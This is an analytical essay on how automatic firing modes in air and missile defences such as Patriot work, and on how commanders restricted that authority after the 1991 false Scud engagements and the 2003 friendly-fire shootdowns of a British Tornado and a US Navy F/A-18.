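# Rollbacks of automated engagement authority after friendly fire and accidents

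## What does it mean to let a weapon fire automatically, and to take that authority back?

Air and missile defences are weapons that find, track and shoot down aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones. Most combine a radar, a computer and a group of launchers or guns, and many have an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that at least 89 countries had such systems.

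Armed forces automate these weapons mainly to save time. Rapier, Britain's main air defence system when SIPRI wrote, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. A tactical ballistic missile, a short-range missile that coasts on a high arc, leaves defenders a few minutes or less. A saturation attack is worse still because it brings more simultaneous threats than people can handle one by one. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, accepts that some attacks demand a high level of automation, even though his account, *Patriot Wars*, is mostly pessimistic.

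The same speed leaves little time to correct a mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces are called fratricide, or friendly fire. After such an accident, commanders may take back some engagement authority, the power to decide to fire on a particular target. A rollback returns a firing decision from a machine to a person, or from a crew to a higher commander. Whether a rollback would have prevented an accident depends on which step of the engagement went wrong.

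### From radar contact to intercept

The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an older field manual, describes a Patriot battery with one radar, eight launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin from which the crew runs everything through a weapons control computer. A battalion headquarters links several batteries, and a tactical director there follows the status of all of them from a similar cabin.

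The radar searches its sector and picks up an echo from an unidentified object in the air. The computer joins the object's successive positions into a track, which gives its speed and path.

The system next classifies the contact by type, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's transmissions. It has little evidence for this. SIPRI found that air defences generally rely on two criteria, trajectory and velocity. The computer on Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships at close range, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed falls within a preset range, none of which shows whose object it is.

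The main tool for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and answer. The right answer marks the aircraft as a friend. An aircraft that doesn't answer correctly may be hostile, or its equipment may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. So IFF can positively identify only friends, as SIPRI notes. Yet the U.S. Army's manual on air and missile defence (2020) lists the lack of a proper friendly code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile.

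IFF has also worked badly in practice. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode IV, the version in use in 2003, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, and that the problem had already appeared in many training exercises. A later version, Mode 5, adds encrypted data exchange, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, describes it only as a component of a wider identification process. Crews also go by agreed routes, heights and times, so when they are unsure about an aircraft flying home along a safe corridor, they presume it is friendly.

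The Army skips most of this identification process for ballistic missiles. Both sides in a war may fly the same type of aircraft, but a ballistic missile has a distinct flight profile, and the Army generally treats one as hostile on that basis. If the computer misclassifies a friendly jet as a ballistic missile, that error can therefore be enough to identify the jet as hostile and make it a target.

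For a hostile track, the computer estimates where and when the threat will strike and pairs it with a launcher. Then a person or the computer decides to fire. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and exchanges data with it, and the computer steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker finds it. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. The Army's "hold fire" order means that crews must also stop missiles already in the air, if technically possible, while "cease fire" lets those missiles continue to the target. Afterwards the crew assesses the result and may shoot again.

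### What a person does in each mode

| | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying and identifying | Operator judges | Computer proposes, operator can check | Computer judges, operator can overrule |
| Launching | Operator fires | Computer recommends, operator approves | Computer fires |
| If the operator does nothing | No shot | No shot | A shot |

Patriot has only the last two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system recommends a shot and fires only if a person approves it, which engineers call having a person "in the loop". Automatic mode puts the person "on the loop", in what Hawley calls supervisory control: the machine runs the task, and a person watches and may intervene. The most important difference is in the bottom row of the table. If the crew is distracted, confused or slow, Patriot does not fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the crew's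 failure to intervene lets it fire.

A weapon can also be automatic for some tasks or targets and not for others. According to an early U.S. Army manual on Patriot, posted online in 2016, the engagement mode (automatic or semi-automatic) is separate from the identification mode (automatic or manual). A battery can therefore require a person to approve every shot while the computer alone decides which contacts count as hostile. SIPRI reports that US warships with the Aegis combat system reserve full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. On Patriot, an "engage hold" order exempts one target from automatic fire while the rest of the system stays in automatic mode.

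### The mode, the rules and the level of approval

Commanders can separately change the weapon's mode, the rules of engagement and the level of command that must approve a shot. People often confuse these three things.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against what and on whose approval force may be used. In air defence, their most visible part is the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on orders from higher command. "Weapons tight", the normal status, allows fire at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows it at anything not positively identified as friendly. When a battery is in semi-automatic mode, a person must approve every shot, and under "weapons free" that person may approve fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. In automatic mode under "weapons tight", the computer fires without human approval,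 but only at targets it has identified as hostile.

The level of approval is the rank at which someone can authorise fire. In a US theatre of war, one area air defence commander, usually the head of the air component, controls air defence fire, including fire from the ground. That commander may delegate the authority through regional commanders and battalions, down to a single team. Under centralised control, a crew must ask a higher headquarters before each engagement. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors engagements and intervenes only by exception. This choice resembles the one between semi-automatic and automatic mode, but at a higher level of command, which probably explains much of the confusion between them. In both cases, someone either approves each shot or can veto shots that will otherwise happen.

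The vocabulary adds to the confusion. In the U.S. Army's 2020 manual, "autonomous operations" means that a unit has lost all communications with its headquarters, so its own commander decides alone. The term does not refer to machines choosing targets.

In that manual, the Army calls for delegating engagement authorisation to the lowest level possible, but also recommends centralised control to minimise the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. In practice, who authorises fire depends on the type of target. Patriot crews typically fire at aircraft on orders from above, whereas units that defend against rockets or small drones cannot wait for orders and act on standing rules. The U.S. Air Force likewise notes in its doctrine that commanders often delegate authority for close-in defence, including against small drones.

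### The levers of a rollback

The quickest way to take back a weapon's authority to fire automatically is to order a change of mode. A commander tells crews to switch from automatic to semi-automatic, and a person must then approve every missile launch. Crews can make or reverse the switch in minutes.

A launcher on standby cannot fire, even if the computer has identified a target. After the first shootdown of 2003, according to Hawley, US commanders put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Once a launcher in that arrangement returns to ready, the computer can fire it without further approval.

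Commanders can also tighten the rules of engagement by ordering a stricter weapons control status, requiring more evidence before anyone declares a contact hostile, or requiring higher-level approval. These steps change the instructions people follow and may leave the machine itself unchanged.

Changes to software, displays and training take longer. The Defense Science Board wanted more "operator involvement and control" in Patriot and expected this to require changes to all three. New software can add a step where the computer must wait for a person. A better display or a longer course gives the operator a better chance of noticing that the machine is wrong, but takes no decisions away from the machine.

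Designers can go further and leave a capability out. The Phalanx gun on ships can engage fast boats as well as missiles, while its land-based relative, Centurion, engages only projectiles in the air. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target. Users can manually adjust some built-in limits, such as the speeds above and below which Phalanx ignores an object.

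Written policy is the slowest way to change a weapon's authority to fire automatically, and it mostly governs weapons that do not exist yet. The main American example is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect control, which is a useful way to sort these measures. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how much trust the machine's performance deserves, which design and testing have to establish. A mode order changes direct control quickly. Most policy works indirectly, and its effect on any particular shot is much harder to trace.

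Some sensible responses to fratricide are not rollbacks, because they don't change who or what makes the firing decision. For example, the Defense Science Board also called for repairing Mode IV and for safe return corridors for aircraft, both of which would save friendly pilots.

Moving approval from a crew to a higher headquarters is also a rollback, but it differs from switching off an automatic mode. Suppose the computer mistakes a returning fighter for a missile. In semi-automatic mode, the crew can refuse the shot, but it has little to go on except the track and the label on its screen. If approval moves to a headquarters, the decision goes to someone who may be able to check flight plans and other radars. That advantage depends on good data links, and the Defense Science Board found them so weak in 2003 that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Asking for approval also takes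 time. The US Air Force took all engagement authority away from Patriot units after the second shootdown, and Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission.

The two changes also take power from different parties. Switching off automatic mode takes a decision from the machine, while requiring approval from a higher level takes one from the crew. In the second case the computer may go on classifying and identifying exactly as before, so an armed force can respond severely to an accident without reducing the decisions it leaves to machines.

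### How to judge a rollback

Four questions help to tell what a particular restriction amounted to.

1. Did the failure cause the change? Armed forces revise orders and software all the time, and a change that follows an accident may have been under way before it. The best evidence is an order or an inquiry that names the accident. "Failure" has to be broad here: the Department of Defense counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as well as malfunctions.
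2. Did it reduce what the machine decides? A switch to semi-automatic mode plainly does. A reprimand, a longer course or a higher level of approval may not.
3. How long did it last? This is often the hardest to establish, since an order can lapse without any announcement and some rules of engagement are secret. Sometimes the only evidence is that a knowledgeable person described the restriction as still in force in a certain year.
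4. What ended it? Lifting a restriction because engineers have repaired the fault is a different matter from lifting it because missiles are on the way.

Rollbacks also have to be set against autonomy creep, a slower movement in the other direction in which machines are gradually allowed to decide more, without one explicit decision to allow it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes an older description of the whole history of automatic control as a gradual takeover of human functions. Bode and Huelss (2017) suggest why armed forces would be prone to creep. They prize efficiency, and greater autonomy can improve reaction time and reliability, so their ordinary procedures give them reasons to remove people from decisions. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts's study of 28 air defence systems, argues that decades of automation have already "incrementally diminished"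 human control over particular uses of force. Creep lacks the date and named decision-maker that a rollback usually has, so counting rollbacks alone is a poor guide to the overall direction.

One expectation is that accidents check the creep toward autonomy. After a weapon kills a force's own people or its allies, inquiries follow, and commanders who have seen the machine err stop trusting it with the decision to fire. The opposite expectation is that armed forces forget during wars, as crews move on, the threat grows, and a restriction that delays firing by seconds comes to look more dangerous than the error it was meant to prevent. If the first is right, restrictions should outlast the emergency that produced them and hold when the next large missile threat appears, whereas under the second they should be lifted at that point.

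## How did Patriot gain an automatic mode and come to shoot down a British Tornado?

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic for automatic engagements came from Safeguard, an older weapon with a very different job. Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then traded away in arms control. Hawley worked on studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in January 1984.

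Safeguard was built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person authorized it to fire, the computer mostly ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, since people under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where a computer has far more chances to mistake one object for another. Its designers still carried over a nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode, which gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

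Even so, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the early studies Hawley worked on supported the opposite view, at least for ordinary aircraft. The engagement logic was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available from Safeguard and might be needed in some Cold War emergencies.

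The earliest limit on Patriot's automatic mode came before any accident and was only an instruction to operators. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual, had them choose between automatic and semi-automatic mode according to their unit's standing procedures. Those procedures may well have ruled out automatic mode, but the system did not prevent operators from using it.

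### Scuds and phantom targets in 1991

The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft. In 1988 it began upgrading the system to give it a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and that ability was barely ready when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Joe DeAntona, who commanded a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia, told Davis (*Scud Buster*, 2021) that his battery deployed with the only two new anti-missile interceptors the Army had.

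Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left crews too little time to work through each step of an engagement, so they switched Patriot to automatic. Their first celebrated success came at about 4 a.m. on 18 January 1991, when a battery guarding an airfield in eastern Saudi Arabia fired at an incoming missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Patriot Defensive Missile Battery Passes First Scud Test in a Flash* (1991) reports that two lieutenants and a sergeant were watching the system, and the computer gave the order to fire. Some eyewitnesses said the Scud was no more than 1,000 feet up when the Patriot hit it.

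There was no Scud, because Iraq did not attack that area with a ballistic missile until the evening of 20 January, according to *False Alarms and False Targets*, a post-war review by the U.S. Department of Defense. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* pointed out that an advocacy group was still commemorating the engagement twenty years later as the first successful missile defence in war.

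False detections of this kind were common in the first week. Patriot radars picked up stray signals from American radar aircraft, jamming pods, airport radars and communications equipment, partly because the back of the radar unit was open to them. Flawed software then misidentified the signals as incoming missiles. The Department of Defense counted 20 false detections. Batteries fired at some of them, launching 22 or 24 missiles in total, depending on the report. The Saudi Press Agency announced at the time that two Patriots in Riyadh had been launched accidentally because of a technical error. *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent*, in the Los Angeles Times, described that statement as peculiar.

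According to the Department of Defense, soldiers had no part in firing decisions during the first days of the air war, but units later changed to a "manual" mode in which operators decided whether to fire. This almost certainly refers to Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

The evidence for this early rollback is decent but thin. The U.S. Department of Defense cites two documents for it. One is an Army summary, "Patriot TBM Engagement Modes", dated 24 January 1991, the day after the last phantom engagement the review found. The other, Simon's *The Patriot Missile. Performance in the Gulf War Reviewed* (1996), is weaker support for a change in American units. Simon mentions the switch only through Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli analyst who thought it helped somewhat with a different problem, which was that Patriot's computer could not tell a Scud's warhead from the debris when the missile broke up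 as it fell. Israel certainly seems to have made the change. In Frontline's *Atkinson on the scuds*, the journalist Rick Atkinson says the Israelis, who doubted American claims for Patriot, switched their batteries from automatic to manual, which caused friction with Washington for almost the whole war.

So crews in both places probably went back to approving each shot after the system had performed badly. It is harder to tell whether this helped, because engineers were changing the software and fitting makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars at about the same time, and the Department of Defense presumes that those repairs ended the phantom engagements. If so, the main reason for the restriction disappeared within days of its introduction. The public accounts give no date for when it lapsed.

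The switch to manual had little lasting effect on the Army. Hawley, whose history of Patriot omits it, describes an Army that came home "very full of itself" and placed unwarranted trust in automatic mode despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. That confidence rested partly on interception rates that were soon revised down. According to Simon, the Army first claimed success rates of 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then cut them to 70% and 40%, and a ten-month congressional investigation found little proof that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds.

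In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automation for the Army's air defence school at Fort Bliss, Texas. He concluded from research on how people work with automated systems that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but failed to persuade them. He made his case in a paper, "The Human Side of Automation", which he did not publish at the time. The project ended late that year and he moved on to other work.

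Hawley is the only source here for how the Army received the warning, and he wrote long after the 2003 shootdowns had proved him right. The substance of the warning has better support, because the Defense Science Board, which had no stake in the 1992 argument, also found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software of a largely automatic system.

### How the Tornado came to look like a missile

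Patriot was deployed to Iraq in 2003 to defend against missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Iraq's air force did not fly during the war. A friendly pilot was therefore fairly safe from Patriot as long as the computer classified the plane as an aircraft rather than a missile.

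Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot destroyed it at 2348 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates are used. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a fairly detailed summary of the RAF board of inquiry.

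1. Before the engines started, ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, and found it working. They did not test the other modes. The set then failed, most likely because it lost power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the mission.
2. The Patriot battery was nearly cut off. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had no data link and no wide picture of the airspace. Nor did it have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
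3. The Tornado began its descent, keeping to the published speeds and heights. The planners who wrote those procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.
4. The battery's computer matched the descent to its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.
5. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer.
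6. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Patriot struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

The classification in step four contributed most to the shootdown. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had held fire, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

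Training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system rather than hold fire. It covered generic threats instead of Iraq's weapons or the signs of a false alarm. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives one reason why crews lean towards firing. A missile that gets through might kill thousands of people, whereas a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft kills fewer than ten. Crews also have a more personal reason to fire at an anti-radiation missile, because it is homing in on their own radar.

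*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a longer analysis from MIT, examines why no level of command kept the battery and the aircraft apart. The radio relay between the crew and headquarters was too slow for checking a single contact within a minute. Headquarters could still have used it beforehand to tell the battery to narrow its missile criteria, which the crew could have entered by hand, but never sent that instruction. Higher up, the land and air commands had liaison staff in each other's headquarters, yet still produced an approach route that didn't account for the batteries.

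McCarthy also argues that the missing Mode 1 codes deprived the crew of a second check on the aircraft's identity, and the RAF board counted their absence as a contributory factor. This is less convincing, because if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, as the board suspected, it would not have replied in either Mode 1 or Mode 4.

American and British officials emphasized different causes. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more informative because some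 IFF sets will always fail in a large air campaign. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, as the board accepted, but the criteria, the rules and the battery's isolation explain why one failed set led to two deaths.

### Did the crew fire, or did the system?

The British summary does not state whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode, and other writers have supplied this detail in different ways. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) drew on a briefing by defence officials, while the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal (2004) worked from the British summary.

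| Account | Who or what fired | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | The crew launched, after about a minute to decide | Board with access to witness statements, wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder |
| American Forces Press Service | The crew fired in "perceived self-defense" | U.S. Central Command's investigation |
| The Times | "Human intervention and technical failure" | A senior British defence source |
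| FlightGlobal | Operators shot it down, with the system in "autonomous mode" | The British summary |
| Bertuccelli | "Believed to be" automatic mode | Student slides dated the day before the British summary came out |
| Defense Science Board | A "largely automatic" operating protocol | A review of Patriot in the whole war |
| Hawley | Implies automatic: batteries could "remain" in it after the Tornado | Long experience of Patriot and a post-war study for the Army |

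Part of the disagreement is only about the word "autonomous." The RAF board and McCarthy both use it in the Army's sense, to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. FlightGlobal attributes the battery's "autonomous mode" to missing communications equipment, so its phrase has the same origin and isn't evidence that the computer fired.

Hawley's account is harder to dismiss, because he knew the system well and investigated the shootdowns for the Army. He writes that the batteries in the later shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could set automatic fire for one type of target. The battery that hit the Tornado might then have been set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, while a person still had to approve a shot at an anti-radiation missile. That could reconcile the two sides, but it is an inference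 that no public document confirms.

A person most likely launched the missile on the computer's prompting, though the battery may have been fully automatic, with the crew deciding only to let the shot go ahead. The British wording fits the second possibility less well, because it describes the crew launching the missile and considers what would have happened if they "had delayed firing". The board had also seen the witness statements, which nobody who argues that the battery was fully automatic cites.

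If that is right, semi-automatic mode would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew was in effect already working that way. The fatal error came earlier, when the computer classified a descending aircraft as a missile. By the time the crew had to decide, the screen showed an incoming missile, the lack of an IFF response seemed to confirm it, and the rules allowed them to fire. People tend to accept a machine's output under such conditions. A useful restriction would have limited what the computer could label as a missile, or what a crew could do about that label without other evidence.

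### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

Soon afterwards, on 24 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The pilot fired first, with a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured no one. Bertuccelli dates the incident to 25 March. The Defense Science Board counts it as a third case of fratricide and attributes it to the pilot's belief that the battery was an enemy one.

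Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot had done the right thing. He also asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all in a war where any aircraft in the sky was almost by definition American or British. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot crew feared an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and did not think they were shooting at an aircraft. The Times reported that Iraq fired no such missiles during the war, though the American F-16 pilot did fire one at a Patriot.

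False tracks were not rare in 2003. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, described targets that did not exist and American aircraft that appeared as incoming ballistic missiles. He compared the experience to a bad science fiction film. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) previewed a *60 Minutes* broadcast that used his account. Crews who had heard about the false targets of 1991 would have recognised the problem, but Bertuccelli notes that the simulators did not train operators for it.

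### One sortie in 20,500, or two shots in 11

The Defense Science Board blamed the incidents on three shortfalls. First, IFF performed badly, and the Board was puzzled that years of poor results in exercises had not created the will to fix it. Second, the major air defence systems, including Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft, did not share a common picture of who was in the sky. Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were suited to a different kind of war from the one that was fought. Better IFF or a shared picture would have helped the Tornado whichever mode Patriot was in. Only the Board's criticism of the operating philosophy, which it supported with figures, bears on how much decision-making should be automated.

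Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. In the same period Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which was every one that threatened a defended area. They also shot down two friendly aircraft. These figures give two very different error rates:

- Per friendly sortie: 2 ÷ 41,000, or one wrongful shootdown in 20,500 flights.
- Per engagement: 2 ÷ (9 + 2), or 18% of everything Patriot fired at.

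Both rates are correct. A pilot would want to know the rate per sortie before taking off, but a crew with a target on its screen needs the rate per engagement, because it shows how often a decision to fire was wrong.

The rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered real missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one. Over that many flights, even a very small chance of error produces a number of false targets not far below the number of real ones. If Patriot had faced 900 missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of its engagements would have been wrongful. That is closer to the war its designers had in mind, and the Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic protocol. With nine missiles, keeping wrongful engagements down to 1% would have required no more than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties, an error rate 22 times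 lower than Patriot's actual one.

The calculation is rough. Not every sortie passed a Patriot radar, and some passed several, so the Board thought possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. With only two events, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 18% runs from about 2% to 52%. The calculation also leaves out false tracks at which nobody fired, like those Riggs described, so the computer's rate of misclassification must have been higher than its rate of wrongful shots. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives a worse count, with friendly targets in three of 12 uses, but this seems to include the F-16, at which the battery never fired.

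Hawley counts the same two shootdowns among 11 ballistic missile engagements, but of the two aircraft, the computer had classified only the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Iraq did fire ballistic missiles, and one in ten engagements under that label was wrong. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Iraq fired none of those, so any shot at a supposed Iraqi one was bound to be a mistake. The crew could not have known this on the third day of the air campaign. The officers who left worldwide criteria in the computer were better placed to ask which anti-radiation missiles Iraq could use.

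## What was restricted after the Tornado, and how much of it survived?

The first restriction came within days of the Tornado's loss, when US commanders had Patriot units switch their launchers to standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before launching any missile. On 2 April 2003, when the restriction had been in force for at most ten days, Patriots operating under it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

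Keeping the launchers on standby probably looked like a way to add some caution without losing the speed of automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode was the obvious alternative, but Hawley thinks it gives crews too little help against ballistic missiles, because the steps of such an engagement are too complex and fast for a person to work through. On standby, the computer could work through those steps in advance, and a person only had to allow the launch.

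### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk with a second F/A-18. The Patriots were covering the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish even a summary of its investigation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of an NBC report, each reproduce parts of that summary, and Hawley adds how the crews had set up their batteries. Together they give this sequence:

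1. One battery's crew reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, where operators also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, reported a missile too. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were defending.
3. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and operators in all three places became "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile.
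4. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Two missiles went up.
6. White radioed that he could see the launches, a pair of white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and tried to evade. The missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to his father, who had this from Navy officials.

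The tactical director meant the order only to prepare the batteries. In semi-automatic mode it would have done just that, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so it amounted to an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command, as quoted by NBC News Clone, said that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", that the missiles then launched, and that someone violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. This fits Hawley better. The Post probably merged the order to get ready with the launch that followed.

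Without the standby order, the launchers would already have been ready and the computer would presumably have fired at the same track a little sooner, so the order should not be blamed for bringing the jet down. Standby meant that a person had to act before any launch, but that person believed another decision was still to come. Commanders had in effect moved the decision to fire into a command that sounded like preparation, and at least one officer who had to give that command did not have this in mind. Semi-automatic mode would have avoided the confusion, because in that mode the act that releases the missile is clearly an approval to fire.

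Even a director who fully understood the order might have given it, because the second look relied on the same evidence as the first, and by then two batteries agreed.

The value of their agreement depends on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, which gives no reason for the error, the crews mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley says instead that electromagnetic interference produced a false track and that there was no missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

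Two accounts give this some support. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which ran the Army's Patriots in the war, wrote in its own history that electronic signals had interfered with one another and that this could have contributed to the loss of the US jet. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries standing close together had picked up each other's radar signals and turned them into false targets. He also thought the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft, as one would expect if the system had aimed them at something else.

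Postol was not part of the investigation, but if that account is even roughly right, the two batteries' reports were not independent, because one source of interference could have produced both. In that case, better IFF on White's aircraft might also have done little good, since the track on the screen was not the aircraft.

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board thought the evidence available after the launch was enough to justify aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. If the missiles were in flight for less than ten seconds, the director had only that time to realise that an unintended engagement had begun, decide, against the word of two batteries, that the target was false, and order an abort. The reprimand may never have been issued.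 In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the command had no plans to punish anyone and that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father also did not want anyone punished.

### No shot without the Air Force

After the second shootdown, the Air Force no longer let Patriot crews fire, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. It could impose this rule because it had operational control of Patriot in the war.

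The most important words in the new rule were "even in self-defence", because the crew that hit the Tornado had fired under a self-defence rule that covered anti-radiation missiles. Under the new rule, that crew would have had to ask an air headquarters for permission to fire, and the headquarters might well have known that a pair of Tornados was on its way home.

Aircrews had reason to want the restrictions. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes pilots who responded to a Patriot radar lock by dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling AWACS controllers to get the battery to break its lock. Many of them thought Patriot was a greater threat than any Iraqi missile system. They were probably right to be at least wary, since Patriot had destroyed two aircraft in eleven days.

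The new rule increased the risk to the soldiers Patriot was there to protect. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range missile Iraq was firing. Within that time, the battery now had to send a request through the battalion to the Air Force and wait for a decision to come back. For a battery as cut off as the one that shot down the Tornado, having to ask permission was close to being ordered not to fire. Hawley judges that the rule took Patriot "out of the fight".

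The approval requirement did no harm during the invasion, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage after it was imposed. Patriot launched nothing more during the invasion, and all nine of its successful engagements came before the restriction. Hawley attributes the lack of harm to luck, which seems fair, although the Air Force may also have judged that the missile threat was fading as US troops closed on Baghdad. We therefore don't know whether approval could have come in time.

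This was a much more severe measure than the standby order, yet it did nothing to change how the computer classified what it saw.

### Did commanders also ban automatic mode?

Some accounts describe a more direct restriction. Trench Art reports that after the F/A-18's loss, US commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes, told pilots to rely on unencrypted IFF, which worked better, and got a promise from the Army to fix Patriot. It does not date the ban or name the commander who issued it.

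Such an order is plausible. After the Tornado and F-16 incidents, Central Command was already considering "procedural changes", according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. But Trench Art's description could equally be a loose version of one of the two measures Hawley describes. Its mention of launchers fits the standby order. And once the Air Force had to approve every shot, a battery could hardly let its computer fire on its own, so the new rule would have prevented automatic firing whether or not anyone wrote a separate ban.

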